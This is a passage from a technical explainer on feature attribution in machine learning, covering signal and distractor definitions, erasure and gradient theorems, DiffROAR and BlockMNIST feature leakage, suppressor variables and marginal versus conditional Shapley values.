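The first part contains all the information about the label. The second is noise, independent of both the label and t. Raising x₂ by 1 and x₁ by k changes only the noise and leaves the output of f* the same. To ignore the noise component, f* has to give the feature x₂ a negative weight. *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* uses a simpler version of this example, in which the same noise enters both features equally and the weights (1, −1) cancel it completely.

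Feature attributions score features, not components. A theorem that f* ignores the noise component would therefore not imply a zero score for x₂.

### The erasure theorem

Bhalla and colleagues define the signal and the distractor more strictly. Their mask must satisfy two conditions:

p(y | x) = p(y | x⊙m) and p(y | x⊙(1−m)) = p(y).

The kept part must give the same label probabilities as the whole input, and the discarded part must carry no information about the label. The decomposition uses the sparsest mask that meets both conditions. A mask that keeps everything always qualifies, so a decomposition always exists, but it may have no distractor. In the Gaussian example, discarding x₂ violates the first condition, so both features are signal. The mask can again vary between inputs. The notation x⊙m stands for the values of the kept features, and the choice of which to keep does not itself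 count as evidence.

Bhalla and colleagues treat this mask as the correct attribution and ask when an erasure method finds it. Their method replaces the discarded features with values from a random input q, drawn from a distribution Q that does not depend on x or the label:

x_s = m⊙x + (1−m)⊙q.

The attribution is the sparsest mask for which the model's output on x_s differs from its output on x by at most ε on average. A feature scores one if the mask keeps it and zero otherwise. Filling the discarded pixels with the dataset's average colour is a special case in which q is always the same. For f* at the Gaussian input (0.5, 1), replacing x₂ by 0 changes the probability of z = +1 from 0.028 to 0.970. So if ε is small and Q often gives values near 0, the mask must keep the suppressor x₂, which is also the correct answer under their definition.

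The choice of Q affects the result, because the mask has to keep the sky if an unnatural fill there changes the classifier's prediction. Bhalla and colleagues call a model Q-robust if no other replacement distribution gives sparser masks on average. They prove that this method recovers the correct masks for a predictor that is Bayes-optimal and Q-robust, as long as the dataset has a "non-redundant signal". A corollary is that the method fails for models that are not Q-robust.

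A signal is non-redundant if the sparsest mask that satisfies the first condition alone is also the sparsest that satisfies both. Erasure tests only whether the output changes, so if a dataset contains two copies of an informative measurement, erasure keeps only one. But the other copy also predicts the label, so a mask that discards it fails the second condition, and the correct mask keeps both. Photographs of objects are often redundant. If a camel's head is enough to identify it, an erasure mask can leave out the hump, which the decomposition has to keep. Even in Bhalla and colleagues' own test with handwritten digits, the correct mask contains every pixel of the main digit, though part of a digit is often enough to recognise it.

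### Two problems in the recovery proof

The proof sets ε = 0 and first lets Q be the distribution of the distractors. It then assumes that every recombined input x_s could occur, so that f* is defined there. This is a strong assumption. A distractor taken from a camel photograph has a camel-shaped hole where the mask removed the animal. If it is combined with a smaller camel, or one in a different position, part of the hole stays visible.

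The assumption can fail even without holes. In the earlier example with x₁ = ±r and x₂ = r, the input (2, 2) is possible, but replacing x₂ with 1 gives the impossible input (2, 1). A predictor can be optimal on all four possible inputs and still output 0.5 at (2, 1). Erasure with the distractor distribution would then keep x₂, although f* can be computed without it.

The second problem is in the part of the proof that covers other choices of Q. A Q-robust model's masks are at least as sparse on average as those from the distractor distribution, which the proof assumes are correct. The proof concludes that the two sets of masks are the same, but some Q may give masks sparser than the correct ones.

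A dataset with four equally likely inputs shows this. Let x₁ be the label, +1 or −1, and let x₂ be a separate fair coin flip, also +1 or −1. The correct mask keeps x₁ for every input, and the signal is non-redundant. Let q always be (1, 1). The mask can then discard everything when the label is +1, because (1, 1) has the same label, but it must keep x₁ when the label is −1, so it keeps half a feature on average. A Q-robust predictor must have masks at least this sparse. The correct masks keep one feature each, so no optimal predictor can satisfy the theorem on this dataset.

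The corollary fails here too. If q consists of two independent fair coins, every recombined input can occur and erasure finds the correct mask. But f* is not Q-robust for this Q, because always using (1, 1) gives sparser masks.

If the choice of features to keep counted as evidence, the theorem would exclude some of the simplest classification problems. A mask that keeps x₁ for one label and nothing for the other would reveal the label and satisfy the first condition with half a feature on average. The signal would then no longer be non-redundant, so the theorem would not apply to this dataset. The same trick works on any dataset with two equally common labels that the input always determines, as long as the kept feature is never zero.

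A narrower result does hold, and it does not need Q-robustness. Suppose the correct mask is the same for all inputs, every recombination of features can occur, and Q draws whole inputs at random from the data. With ε = 0, a mask passes the test only if f* gives the same output for essentially every replacement. The kept features then give the same label probabilities as the whole input, so the mask meets the first condition. The correct mask also passes the test. If the signal is non-redundant, no sparser mask can pass, so erasure finds the correct mask, apart from ties.

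Q-robustness may still be useful in practice, because ordinary fills such as a plain colour usually produce images outside the support, where a Bayes-optimal network can output anything. Bhalla and colleagues therefore train networks to tolerate such fills.

### What survives under each definition

The Gaussian family from the previous section includes all four kinds of feature. This table shows how the two definitions classify x₂ when x₁ is also available and the same mask applies to every input:

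| x₂ is | Srinivas and colleagues | Bhalla and colleagues | Does f* use x₂? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary signal | Signal | Signal | Yes |
| Redundant proxy | Signal | Signal | No |
| Suppressor | Distractor | Signal | Yes |
| Irrelevant distractor | Distractor | Distractor | No |

The third row is a counterexample to the gradient theorem under its own paper's definition, but the theorem is true under Bhalla and colleagues' definition. If p(y | x) = p(y | x⊙m), and the same mask applies to nearby inputs, then f* does not change when the discarded features change slightly, so its gradient with respect to them is zero. This argument does not use the second condition.

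Under both definitions, even a perfect gradient map can leave out part of the signal. A redundant proxy belongs to the signal, but f* gives it no weight. The non-redundancy condition in the erasure theorem excludes such cases.

Fewer features also count as distractors under the stricter definition. Srinivas and colleagues note that some datasets have none even under their definition. In ordinary handwritten digits, for example, the background is always zero and the whole digit predicts the label. Where the whole input is signal, Srinivas and colleagues do not expect even an optimal classifier's gradients to be interpretable. Under Bhalla and colleagues' definition, a sky that helps a classifier correct for the lighting is also signal. A user would have to know that the sky adds nothing to p(y | x), the function f* computes, before calling it a distractor.

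## Why do trained classifiers' attributions highlight distractors that an optimal predictor would ignore?

If p(y | x) does not depend on the sky in the cow and camel photographs, the sky is an irrelevant distractor and f* ignores it. A trained classifier's attributions may still highlight it. The training data do not determine how the classifier responds to skies that never occur, and many attribution methods measure that response. A gradient map can also highlight an empty part of one image because other images have an animal there. A classifier trained on a limited number of examples also picks up chance patterns.

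### Accuracy does not fix the gradient

Take two features, where x₂ is always 0, like a corner pixel that is black in every image. The functions

f(x) = x₁ and g(x) = x₁ + 100·x₂

have the same output on every input that can occur, so no test set can tell them apart. Yet the gradient with respect to x₂ is 0 for f, while for g it is 100, a hundred times the gradient with respect to x₁.

Whether another attribution method separates the two functions depends on where it evaluates them. These are the scores of x₂ at the input (1, 0), on a scale where 0 is black and 0.5 is grey:

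| Method | Score under f | Score under g |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0 | 100 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, grey baseline | 0 | −50 |
| Erasure, black fill | 0 | 0 |
| Erasure, grey fill | 0 | −50 |
| Shapley values, fill from other real inputs | 0 | 0 |

A black baseline is harmless here only because the pixel is always black. If the pixel were always white, with g(x) = x₁ + 100·(x₂ − 1), both a black baseline and gradient times input would give x₂ a score of 100.

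The same problem arises when no single pixel is constant. Suppose two neighbouring sky pixels, a and b, always have the same brightness. Adding 100·(a − b) to a classifier's output doesn't change the output on real images, but it raises the gradient for a by 100 and lowers the gradient for b by 100. Shapley values that treat the pixels as independent also change, because they combine a from one image with b from another. Shapley values based on the expected output given the known pixels stay the same, because they average only over inputs that can occur.

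In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) prove the general result that when data lie on a low-dimensional manifold, a classifier's outputs on the data do not determine the component of its gradient perpendicular to that manifold.

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) name these two properties in *Null importance*. A feature is functionally null if changing it does not change the function's output anywhere in the input space. It is statistically null if it has no association with the label, where association can be marginal or conditional. In the example, x₂ has neither type of association, but it is functionally null only for f. The functional definition does not refer to the data distribution, so a non-zero gradient correctly shows that g depends on the feature but is not evidence about the data.

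Training can produce functions like g. In a linear model, each step of gradient descent changes the weight on x₂ in proportion to x₂, so if x₂ is always 0, the weight keeps its random starting value unless a penalty shrinks it. In deep networks, however, what the maps show comes mainly from training rather than the random start. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, compared input gradients before and after training on four image benchmarks. The gradients were at least ten times larger after training and uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

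Srinivas and colleagues measured the response away from the data more directly. They trained ResNet18s, a standard type of convolutional image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They used an autoencoder, which compresses images and reconstructs them, to estimate which small changes keep an image on the data manifold. With little or no regularisation, random changes off the manifold altered the networks' output more than random changes of the same size along it. This fits the argument above but does not prove a flaw in the networks, because even f* has nearly all of its gradient off the manifold in the heartbeat example with a little added noise.

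### Erasing a region creates an input the classifier never saw

A gradient of zero is no protection against this problem when the method is erasure. Suppose the brightness of the sky, x₂, is always between 0.6 and 1, and a classifier computes

h(x) = x₁ + 10·max(0, 0.5 − x₂).

On every real image, h equals x₁ and has zero gradient with respect to the sky. Covering the sky in black raises h by 5, so an erasure method scores the sky as important. Integrated gradients with a black baseline does too, because its path from black to the real sky passes through brightness levels below 0.5.

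Filling the sky with its average brightness, 0.8, would solve the problem for this function but not for photographs. In a photograph, a patch of average colour has a sharp edge and no texture, and a network may respond to either. Bhalla and colleagues note that one could fill the hole with something natural-looking, but this takes a large generative model, which can have its own biases and is hard to interpret.

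They also measured the size of the effect on their Hard MNIST dataset, in which a large handwritten digit sits at a random place on a coloured background, among smaller digits and patches of noise. Only the large digit determines the label. They replaced everything else with the dataset's average colour and compared the network's probabilities before and after. The absolute changes summed to 0.107 across the classes, equivalent to moving about five percentage points of probability from one class to another, although the removed pixels carried no information about the label.

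The change was much smaller, 0.0032, in a set of chest X-rays where Bhalla and colleagues had added a faint patch of noise to every healthy image. When they moved the patch to the pneumonia images, accuracy fell from 100% to 0%, which shows that the network relied entirely on the patch. The rest of the X-ray is not strictly a distractor, because pneumonia is visible in the lungs. A uniform fill therefore sometimes does little harm, depending on the network and the data.

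Methods that replace features are not clearly better than gradients in these tests. Bhalla and colleagues measured how well the highest-scoring pixels overlapped with the pixels of the large digit, where 1 is a perfect match. Input gradients scored 0.117. SHAP, which replaces pixels, scored only 0.036, which they describe as similar to random attributions. We can't tell from the overlap alone how much of SHAP's failure comes from the replaced pixels and how much from the network.

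### Measuring gradients on real images with DiffROAR

Real photographs have no labels marking the distractors, so Shah and colleagues tested a weaker claim, that pixels with large gradients are more useful for classification than pixels with small ones. For each pixel, they used the size of the gradient of the predicted class's raw score.

The test keeps some pixels of each image and sets the rest to zero. Let A be a rule that chooses which pixels to keep, and write x^A for the resulting image. The predictive power of A is the best accuracy that any network f of a given architecture M can reach on such images:

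PredPower(A) = max over f in M of P(f(x^A) = y).

Shah and colleagues estimate it by training a new network on the altered images, so that the zeros are no longer unfamiliar. They then compare the k% of pixels with the largest gradients to the k% with the smallest:

DiffROAR(k) = PredPower(top k%) − PredPower(bottom k%).

A positive value supports the claim and a negative value contradicts it. Ranking the pixels at random gives zero on average. The name comes from ROAR ("remove and retrain"), an earlier test that used only the top-ranked pixels. In that test, input gradients did no better than a random ranking.

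They applied the measure to four benchmarks, averaging over five runs, and compared standard networks with adversarially trained ones, which learn from images altered slightly so as to cause errors:

| Benchmark | Network | DiffROAR with standard training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Fully connected, two hidden layers | Positive at every k below 100% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | Fully connected, two hidden layers | About the same as a random ranking at most k |
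| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | Negative for k below 40% |
| ImageNet-10 (80,000 photographs in ten broad classes) | ResNet18 | Negative for k below 40% |

On the two photograph benchmarks, a new network learned more from the pixels with the smallest gradients than from those with the largest. With adversarial training, DiffROAR was positive for the fully connected networks at every k below 100%, and the ResNets also did reasonably well. On SVHN at k = 10%, the adversarially trained ResNets scored roughly 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the standard networks.

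Three other convolutional architectures gave less extreme results. At k = 20%, DiffROAR was about −5 points for a standard DenseNet121, 2 for an InceptionV3 and 1 for a VGG11, compared with roughly 15 after adversarial training. The pattern on CIFAR-10 stayed the same when retraining used a different learning rate, momentum or weight decay, and when random noise instead of zeros replaced the removed pixels.

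Retraining strongly affected the results. When Shah and colleagues skipped it and used the original networks to classify the altered images, both the standard and the adversarially trained fully connected networks passed the test, while standard ResNets still failed. Without retraining, such a test partly measures how each architecture handles unfamiliar inputs, which is again the erasure problem.

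A negative DiffROAR does not prove that a classifier's gradients highlight irrelevant distractors, because even f* can have one. In the earlier Gaussian example, f* gives the suppressor x₂ slightly more weight than x₁. Keeping the top half of the features therefore leaves only x₂, which gives 50% accuracy, and keeping the bottom half leaves only x₁, which gives 86.8%. The DiffROAR of f* is the difference, about −37 points.

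The masks can also reveal the label, because which pixels have large gradients may depend on the predicted class. A retrained network could then classify images partly by the pattern of zeros. Shah and colleagues point out that the method assumes retrained networks learn the same features as the original, and that it is useless if all features are equally informative, for example when every feature is positive for one label and negative for the other.

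### BlockMNIST and feature leakage

Shah and colleagues built the BlockMNIST dataset so that they would know for certain which pixels matter. Each image has two square blocks, one above the other. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label. The null block contains a square pattern of lines that is the same for both labels. The signal block is placed at the top or bottom at random, with equal probability.

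Standard networks reached 99.99% accuracy on new images, but their input gradients highlighted the null block as well as the digit. This happened with both a fully connected network and a ResNet18. After adversarial training, the gradients highlighted only the digit. The results were the same with 2 against 4, 3 against 7, and all ten digits as classes.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the cause was the digit's varying position. The null block is uninformative in any one image, but half of the images have a digit in that position, so those pixels are not distractors across the dataset. Their hypothesis, which they called feature leakage, was that the gradient for one image also highlights places where the signal appears in other images.

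A control experiment tested the hypothesis by fixing the digit at the top of every image. The null block looked the same as before, but a digit never appeared in its position. Standard networks' gradients then highlighted the digit but not the null block, as the hypothesis predicts. This result also rules out the idea that the null block's lines get high scores simply because they have strong edges.

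When Shah and colleagues trained convolutional networks on images with the digit at the top and tested them on images with the digit at the bottom, accuracy fell from 100% to about 55%, close to guessing. The networks did not respond to a digit in the same way wherever it was, though one might expect convolutional networks to do so.

Leakage was not peculiar to plain gradients. On BlockMNIST, five other methods also highlighted the null block:

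- integrated gradients
- SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image
- guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient
- layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer
- occlusion

When the digit was fixed at the top, all of these methods highlighted it, but layer-wise relevance propagation still highlighted the null block in the ResNet18, so leakage does not fully explain that method's attributions.

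To test whether the networks use the null block, Shah and colleagues set all of its pixels to zero. The predicted class stayed the same for almost every image, so they concluded that the predictions depend only on the digit. But a class can stay the same while its score changes, and occlusion and the gradient both measure changes in the score. The gradient in the null block describes how the score would change if faint strokes of a digit appeared there. Shah and colleagues accept that this seems natural in hindsight, but they call it misleading because a user would take the highlighted pattern to be a reason for the prediction.

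Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, repeated the experiment with integrated gradients and again found high scores on the null block, for a classifier with 99.17% accuracy. They interpret this as the classifier wrongly using the null block in its decisions, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier result that blanking the block hardly ever changes the predicted class. Their results suggest another interpretation, that the data do not determine how much a classifier leaks. Editing the network with a single corrected image cut their leakage score from 3.597 to 2.417 and left the accuracy at 99.03%, so two classifiers can have almost the same accuracy on BlockMNIST but quite different leakage scores.

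The 2021 experiments covered fully connected and convolutional networks but not vision transformers, a now common alternative that divides an image into patches. They therefore do not show how much vision transformers' attributions highlight distractors.

### Why training favours leakage

Shah and colleagues also proved that leakage occurs in a simplified version of BlockMNIST. Each input has d blocks of numbers, and the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One of the first d/2 blocks, chosen at random, contains y·u, where u is a fixed vector of length 1. Every block also contains noise of length at most η, with η < 1/(10d). The last d/2 blocks contain only noise.

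The theorem concerns networks with one infinitely wide hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their weighted input when it is positive and 0 otherwise. Chizat and Bach had shown that when both layers of such a network are trained, gradient descent leads to a max-margin classifier if it converges. A max-margin classifier makes the smallest value of y·f(x) over all inputs as large as possible for a fixed total size of the weights. Shah and colleagues prove that there is a max-margin classifier whose gradient has the same non-zero length on each of the first d/2 blocks, whichever of them holds the signal, and is zero on the rest.

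The proof constructs this classifier from only two units. With d = 10, one number per block and no noise, both units depend only on the sum

s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅,

and the network's output is about 0.204·s. The sum is enough to classify every input, because four of the five numbers are always zero. But the sum has the same derivative with respect to all five, so the gradient cannot show which one was non-zero.

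Training might lead to this solution because its margin is larger. A network could instead give each place its own pair of units, inactive unless that place is non-zero. The gradient would then highlight only the signal, but ten units would have to share the weight instead of two, so the margin would be at most 0.05 instead of 0.204.

The theorem proves that one max-margin classifier leaks, but not that all of them do or that training converges. Shah and colleagues therefore trained networks with 10,000 hidden units on the ten-number version. These classified every test input correctly, and their gradients were equal on all five signal places, as the theorem predicts. When the researchers adversarially trained a network of the same size against changes of up to 0.35 in each number, its gradients highlighted only the place with the signal.

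Some leakage would remain even with an ideal predictor, if the data are noisy. Add independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each of the ten numbers, so that f* has a value everywhere. Bayes' rule gives

log[f*/(1 − f*)] = log Σ exp(25·xᵢ) − log Σ exp(−25·xᵢ),

where both sums run over the five signal places. At the input with a 1 in the first place and 0 elsewhere, the derivative is 25 for the first place and 6.25 for each of the other four. Here f* is almost certain that the label is +1, and the most plausible way to be wrong is that a −1 in one of the other places has been hidden by noise. A low value there is faint evidence for −1. It hardly affects the probability, but a gradient map shows relative sizes, so each empty place gets a quarter of the signal's score. In the max-margin network it gets the full score.

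In both cases the gradient is zero on the five places that always contain only noise. Leakage can therefore explain a highlighted sky if animals sometimes appear there, but not if the label never affects those pixels.

### Chance correlations in a finite training set

Even a feature that carries no signal will have some correlation with the label in a particular training set, typically about 1/√n for n examples. Training fits this accidental correlation just as it would fit a real one. The remark by Srinivas and colleagues about linear models therefore also depends on having unlimited data.

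Each weight is small, but there can be many of them. Suppose x₁ = z + η₁ as before, with noise variance 0.8, and we add 1,000 Gaussian noise features with variance 1, independent of each other and of everything else. With unlimited data, least squares gives x₁ a weight of 0.556 and each noise feature a weight of zero. With 10,000 examples, the weight on each noise feature varies randomly with a standard deviation of about 0.007, just over 1% of the weight on x₁. Accuracy on new inputs drops only from 86.8% to about 84.6%.

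A picture of these weights would look right, with one bright feature and a faint background, but the absolute weights of the noise features add up to about ten times the weight of x₁. With 100,000 examples, the total is still about three times the weight of x₁. A score summed over a region can therefore be large even though no pixel in it stands out. If there are more noise features than examples, a linear model can fit every training label from the noise alone.

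These weights persist after retraining on the same examples, because the accidental correlations are still there. Retraining on a fresh sample reveals them as accidental, since the weights on the noise features change sign at random while the weight on x₁ stays close to 0.556.

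## What do attribution methods report when the optimal predictor uses a distractor?

Most attribution methods give a suppressor a non-zero score when the classifier is Bayes-optimal. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues derived the scores that a range of methods give in their two-feature Gaussian example, where x₂ is independent of the label but raises the best possible accuracy from 86.8% to 96.9%. Since the classifier is optimal by construction, a non-zero score for x₂ cannot come from poor training.

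They explain the linear score

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = α(x₁ − k x₂),

whose sign is the optimal decision. With the same numbers as before (s₁² = 0.8, s₂² = 0.5 and c = 0.8), k is about 1.012 and α = 1/√(1 + k²) is about 0.703. The log odds of f* are about 9.9 times this score. The table gives the results for the input (0.5, −0.5), where f is 0.707 and the probability of z = +1 is 0.999. In the last few rows, m stands for the average of f over all inputs with the same x₁, which is α[(1 − c²)x₁ + c² tanh(x₁/s₁²)].

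| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Credits the suppressor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | α = 0.703 | −αk = −0.711 | Yes |
| LIME, up to a common factor | α = 0.703 | −αk = −0.711 | Yes |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | αx₁ = 0.351 | −αk x₂ = 0.356 | Yes |
| Partial dependence | αx₁ = 0.351 | −αk x₂ = 0.356 | Yes |
| Pixel flipping | 2α − α² + α²s₁²(2c² − 1) = 1.02 | α²c²s₁² = 0.25 | Yes |
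| Permutation importance | 2α + 2α²c²s₁² = 1.91 | 2α²c²s₁² = 0.51 | Yes |
| Nearest counterfactual (change in each feature) | −αf(x) = −0.497 | αk f(x) = 0.503 | Yes |
| Shapley values, marginal | αx₁ = 0.351 | −αk x₂ = 0.356 | Yes |
| Shapley values, conditional | ½(f + m) = 0.542 | ½(f − m) = 0.166 | Yes |
| M-plot | m = 0.376 | 0 | No |
| FIRM | standard deviation of m = 0.685 | 0 | No |

The methods use different units, so the numbers can be compared only within a row. Wilming and colleagues' formulas for integrated gradients and counterfactuals do not follow from the definitions, so the table has corrected versions. The corrections do not change their conclusion about either method.

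### Methods that reproduce the weights

Because the classifier is linear, its gradient is its weights, and LIME's coefficients are roughly proportional to those weights. LIME's samples do not follow the correlation between the features in the data, but the classifier gives weight to x₂ only because of that correlation.

Integrated gradients multiplies each weight by the difference between the feature's value and its baseline. With a baseline of zero, the two scores are almost equal and add up to 0.707, the full output. The suppressor's score is zero only if the baseline has the same x₂ as the input. With the baseline (0, −0.5), x₁ still scores 0.351 but x₂ scores zero, although the classifier is the same.

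Partial dependence fixes one feature, draws the others from their overall distribution and averages the output. Because both features have a mean of zero and f is linear, this is the same as setting the other feature to zero, so the partial dependence plot of x₂ is a straight line with a slope of −0.711. Wilming and colleagues drew this line over a scatter plot of f against x₂. The points in the scatter plot show no trend because x₁ tends to rise with x₂ in the data and their effects on f cancel.

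### Methods that measure the loss of accuracy

Pixel flipping removes a feature and measures how much worse the predictions become. For a linear model, Wilming and colleagues set the feature's weight to zero and measure the squared error between f and the label. Removing x₂ raises this error from 0.231 to 0.484, so x₂ gets a score of 0.253.

Permutation importance shuffles a feature's values across the dataset. It assigns the suppressor x₂ exactly twice as much importance as pixel flipping does. Pixel flipping removes x₂, which leaves noise in x₁ that f would otherwise have cancelled. Shuffling leaves the same noise and adds an equal amount, because f then subtracts a value that belongs to another input.

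The extra noise is easier to see in the accuracy. Shuffling x₂ lowers the accuracy of f* by 16 percentage points, to 80.9%, while a classifier built for x₁ alone is only about 10 points less accurate than f*. So more than a third of the drop comes from giving f* a misleading x₂ rather than from losing the information in x₂.

Permutation importance at least ranks x₁ above the suppressor x₂, because the score of x₁ is always higher by 2α. The weights can reverse this order. In another example from Wilming and colleagues, with s₁² = 1, s₂² = 0.15 and c = −0.8, the weights are about 0.44 for x₁ and 0.90 for x₂, while the permutation scores are about 1.11 and 0.24.

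Both methods correctly show that f* needs x₂. Researchers often use pixel flipping to test whether other attributions are "faithful" to a model, and Wilming and colleagues point out that such a test will score an attribution higher for highlighting a suppressor.

### Counterfactuals depend on how one measures distance

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to an input that would change the decision. For a linear classifier f with a unit-length weight vector w, the nearest point on the decision boundary is x − f(x)w. For the input (0.5, −0.5), that point is about (0.003, 0.003), so x₁ falls by 0.497 and the suppressor rises by 0.503.

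Wilming and colleagues warn that a user might wrongly conclude from this that x₂ is correlated with the classifier's decision or causally influences it. The first conclusion would be wrong, but the second is correct. Raising x₂ from −0.5 to 0.5 while x₁ stays at 0.5 lowers the probability of z = +1 from 0.999 to 0.490, which changes the decision. However, x₂ does not influence the true label.

The result also depends on the measure of distance. Ordinary distance ignores the fact that some combinations of feature values are rare in the data. Mahalanobis distance accounts for this by measuring changes relative to the variances and correlation of the noise. With that distance, the nearest counterfactual lowers x₁ by about 1.006 and leaves x₂ unchanged, so a counterfactual method can give this suppressor zero attribution.

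### Two kinds of Shapley value

Shapley values need a value function v(S), which gives the output when only the features in a set S are available. With d features in total, the Shapley value of feature j is

φⱼ = Σ [|S|!(d − |S| − 1)!/d!] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain j. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before j in a random order, as *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) explains. With two features there are only two orders, so

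φ₂ = ½[v({2}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({1})].

Covert and colleagues list the properties that together uniquely determine this formula. The scores sum to the value of all features minus the value of none. Features that contribute equally to every set get equal scores, and a feature that never changes v gets zero. Adding two value functions adds their scores.

These properties concern v, and there are two common ways to get v from a classifier. The marginal version draws the missing features from their overall distribution, whatever the available features are:

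v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

The conditional version averages only over inputs that share the available values:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

If the features are independent, the two versions agree. For a linear model, the marginal Shapley value is the weight times the feature's distance from its mean, so it matches integrated gradients in the table.

The conditional version gives v({1}) = 0.376, v({2}) = 0 and v({1, 2}) = 0.707, with v(∅) = 0. The suppressor contributes 0 when it comes first and 0.331 when it comes second, so its score is the average, 0.166. Conditioning on the data's correlations reduces the suppressor's score by more than half, but not to zero.

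### Conditional Shapley values of an optimal predictor describe the data

For f* itself, the conditional value function has a simple meaning:

E[f*(X) | X_S = x_S] = P(Y = 1 | X_S = x_S).

f* gives each input its true probability of having the label 1, so by the tower property of conditional expectation, its average over all inputs with the same x_S is the share of those inputs with that label. Covert and colleagues use this result to interpret attributions as statements about information in the data. The result also means that every term in the Shapley formula is a label probability, so all Bayes-optimal predictors for a dataset have the same conditional Shapley values, however they compute their outputs.

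In the Gaussian example, with z = +1 as the label 1, the four values are:

- no features: 0.5
- x₁ = 0.5 alone: 0.777
- x₂ = −0.5 alone: 0.5
- both features: 0.999

If x₁ is added first, it raises the probability by 0.277, and x₂ then raises it by another 0.222. If x₂ is added first, it doesn't change the probability, and x₁ then raises it by 0.499. The averages over the two orders are about 0.388 for x₁ and 0.111 for x₂. So x₂ gets more than a fifth of the credit, even though it never changes the probability of the label by itself.

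Marginal Shapley values on the same probability scale are about 0.31 and 0.19. The difference arises when only x₂ is fixed. With x₂ at −0.5 and x₁ drawn from random inputs, the average output of f* is about 0.62, compared with 0.5 among real inputs with x₂ = −0.5. Marginal values don't account for a low x₂ usually coming with a low x₁.

Covert and colleagues prove that only the conditional version is consistent with both the laws of probability and the actual data distribution. Filling in features independently assumes a different distribution, one without correlations. In the example, 0.62 is not the probability of the label given x₂ = −0.5 for any input drawn from the data.

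Conditional values are also harder to compute, because they require the distribution of the missing features given the available ones. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) develops an estimator for continuous features. Covert and colleagues describe how to avoid the problem by training a separate predictor on each set of features. If each predictor is optimal for its set, its outputs are exactly the values needed, by the tower property. But 20 features have more than a million subsets, so it takes less computation to train one network with randomly chosen features missing. The choice of missing features must not depend on the input or the label, because the pattern of missing features could then carry information.

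### The sign of a suppressor's score

A suppressor's conditional Shapley value can be positive for one input and negative for another, even when the other features are the same. In the earlier glucose example from Martin and Haufe, a reading of 140 gives a 0.61 probability of diabetes. Learning that the person ate an average breakfast raises this to 0.93, while learning that they ate a large one lowers it to 0.02. The carbohydrate feature's Shapley value is half of each change, about +0.16 and −0.30, because knowing the breakfast size without the glucose reading doesn't change the probability.

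In Martin and Haufe's plot of many simulated patients, high carbohydrate intake goes with negative Shapley values, which a reader could easily mistake for a protective effect.

### Averages over a whole dataset

The conditional Shapley values of f* average to zero over a whole dataset for every feature, informative or not. A suppressor's positive and negative scores therefore cancel, but the average can't distinguish it from an informative feature. A global measure therefore has to be based on something else, such as predictive power.

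*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) proposes SAGE, which applies the Shapley formula to the reduction in loss that each set of features allows. For f* and log loss, this reduction is the mutual information I(Y; X_S), which measures how much the features in S reduce uncertainty about the label. Feature Xⱼ's score is then a weighted average of I(Y; Xⱼ | X_S), the information about the label that Xⱼ adds to each set S of other features.

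In the Gaussian example, x₁ alone provides about 0.56 bits about the label, x₂ alone provides none, and together they provide 0.88 of the 1 bit needed to determine it. SAGE gives x₁ about 0.72 bits and x₂ about 0.16. These scores are never negative for an optimal predictor, and a feature gets zero only if it adds no information to any set of the others. However, the practical algorithm fills in missing features from their marginal distribution, which makes its results depend more on the classifier's mechanism.

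Wilming and colleagues report one kind of Shapley value that gives the suppressor zero. Its value function is R², the share of the label's variance that a linear model explains. But they get the zero by keeping the full model's weights for every subset of features. Refitting the model for each subset gives an R² of 0.556 with x₁ alone, 0 with x₂ alone and 0.776 with both, so the suppressor gets half of the increase from 0.556 to 0.776, or 0.110. Martin and Haufe also say that the zero holds only for this example and a specific approximation. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe and colleagues list Shapley values among the methods that credit suppressors, but note that this may depend on the value function.

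### Credit for features that the predictor ignores

Conditional and marginal Shapley values both credit suppressors, but they treat redundant proxies differently. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider two bits that are always equal and the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. At the input (1, 1), the output is 0.5 above average. Conditional Shapley values give each bit 0.25, because knowing either one reveals the output. Marginal Shapley values give the first bit 0.5 and the second 0.

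*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) shows that marginal values are always zero for a feature that the function does not depend on, while conditional values need not be. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) gives the linear case, where a feature with zero weight can still have a non-zero conditional value if it is correlated with the other features.

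Conditional Shapley values can be larger for a feature the predictor does not use than for one it does. In the Gaussian family, when ε is about 0.632, x₂ is a redundant proxy and f* depends on x₁ alone. At the input (0.5, 0.5), the conditional Shapley values on the probability scale are 0.137 for x₁ and 0.140 for x₂.

Irrelevant distractors can get credit in the same way. Suppose we add an exact copy of x₂ to the original suppressor example as a third feature, and use a version of f* that ignores the copy. At (0.5, −0.5), x₂ and its copy each get a conditional value of about 0.037, because whichever comes first after x₁ provides the useful information. The copy's marginal value is zero.

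Marginal values can also differ between classifiers that agree on every real input, as with the neighbouring sky pixels earlier. If the label is the value the two bits share, g(x₁, x₂) = x₂ is as optimal as f, but its marginal values are 0 and 0.5 instead of 0.5 and 0. Janzing and colleagues think an attribution should describe the function, so they prefer marginal values, whereas *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) finds uses for both marginal and conditional values.

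### Why M-plots and FIRM give zero

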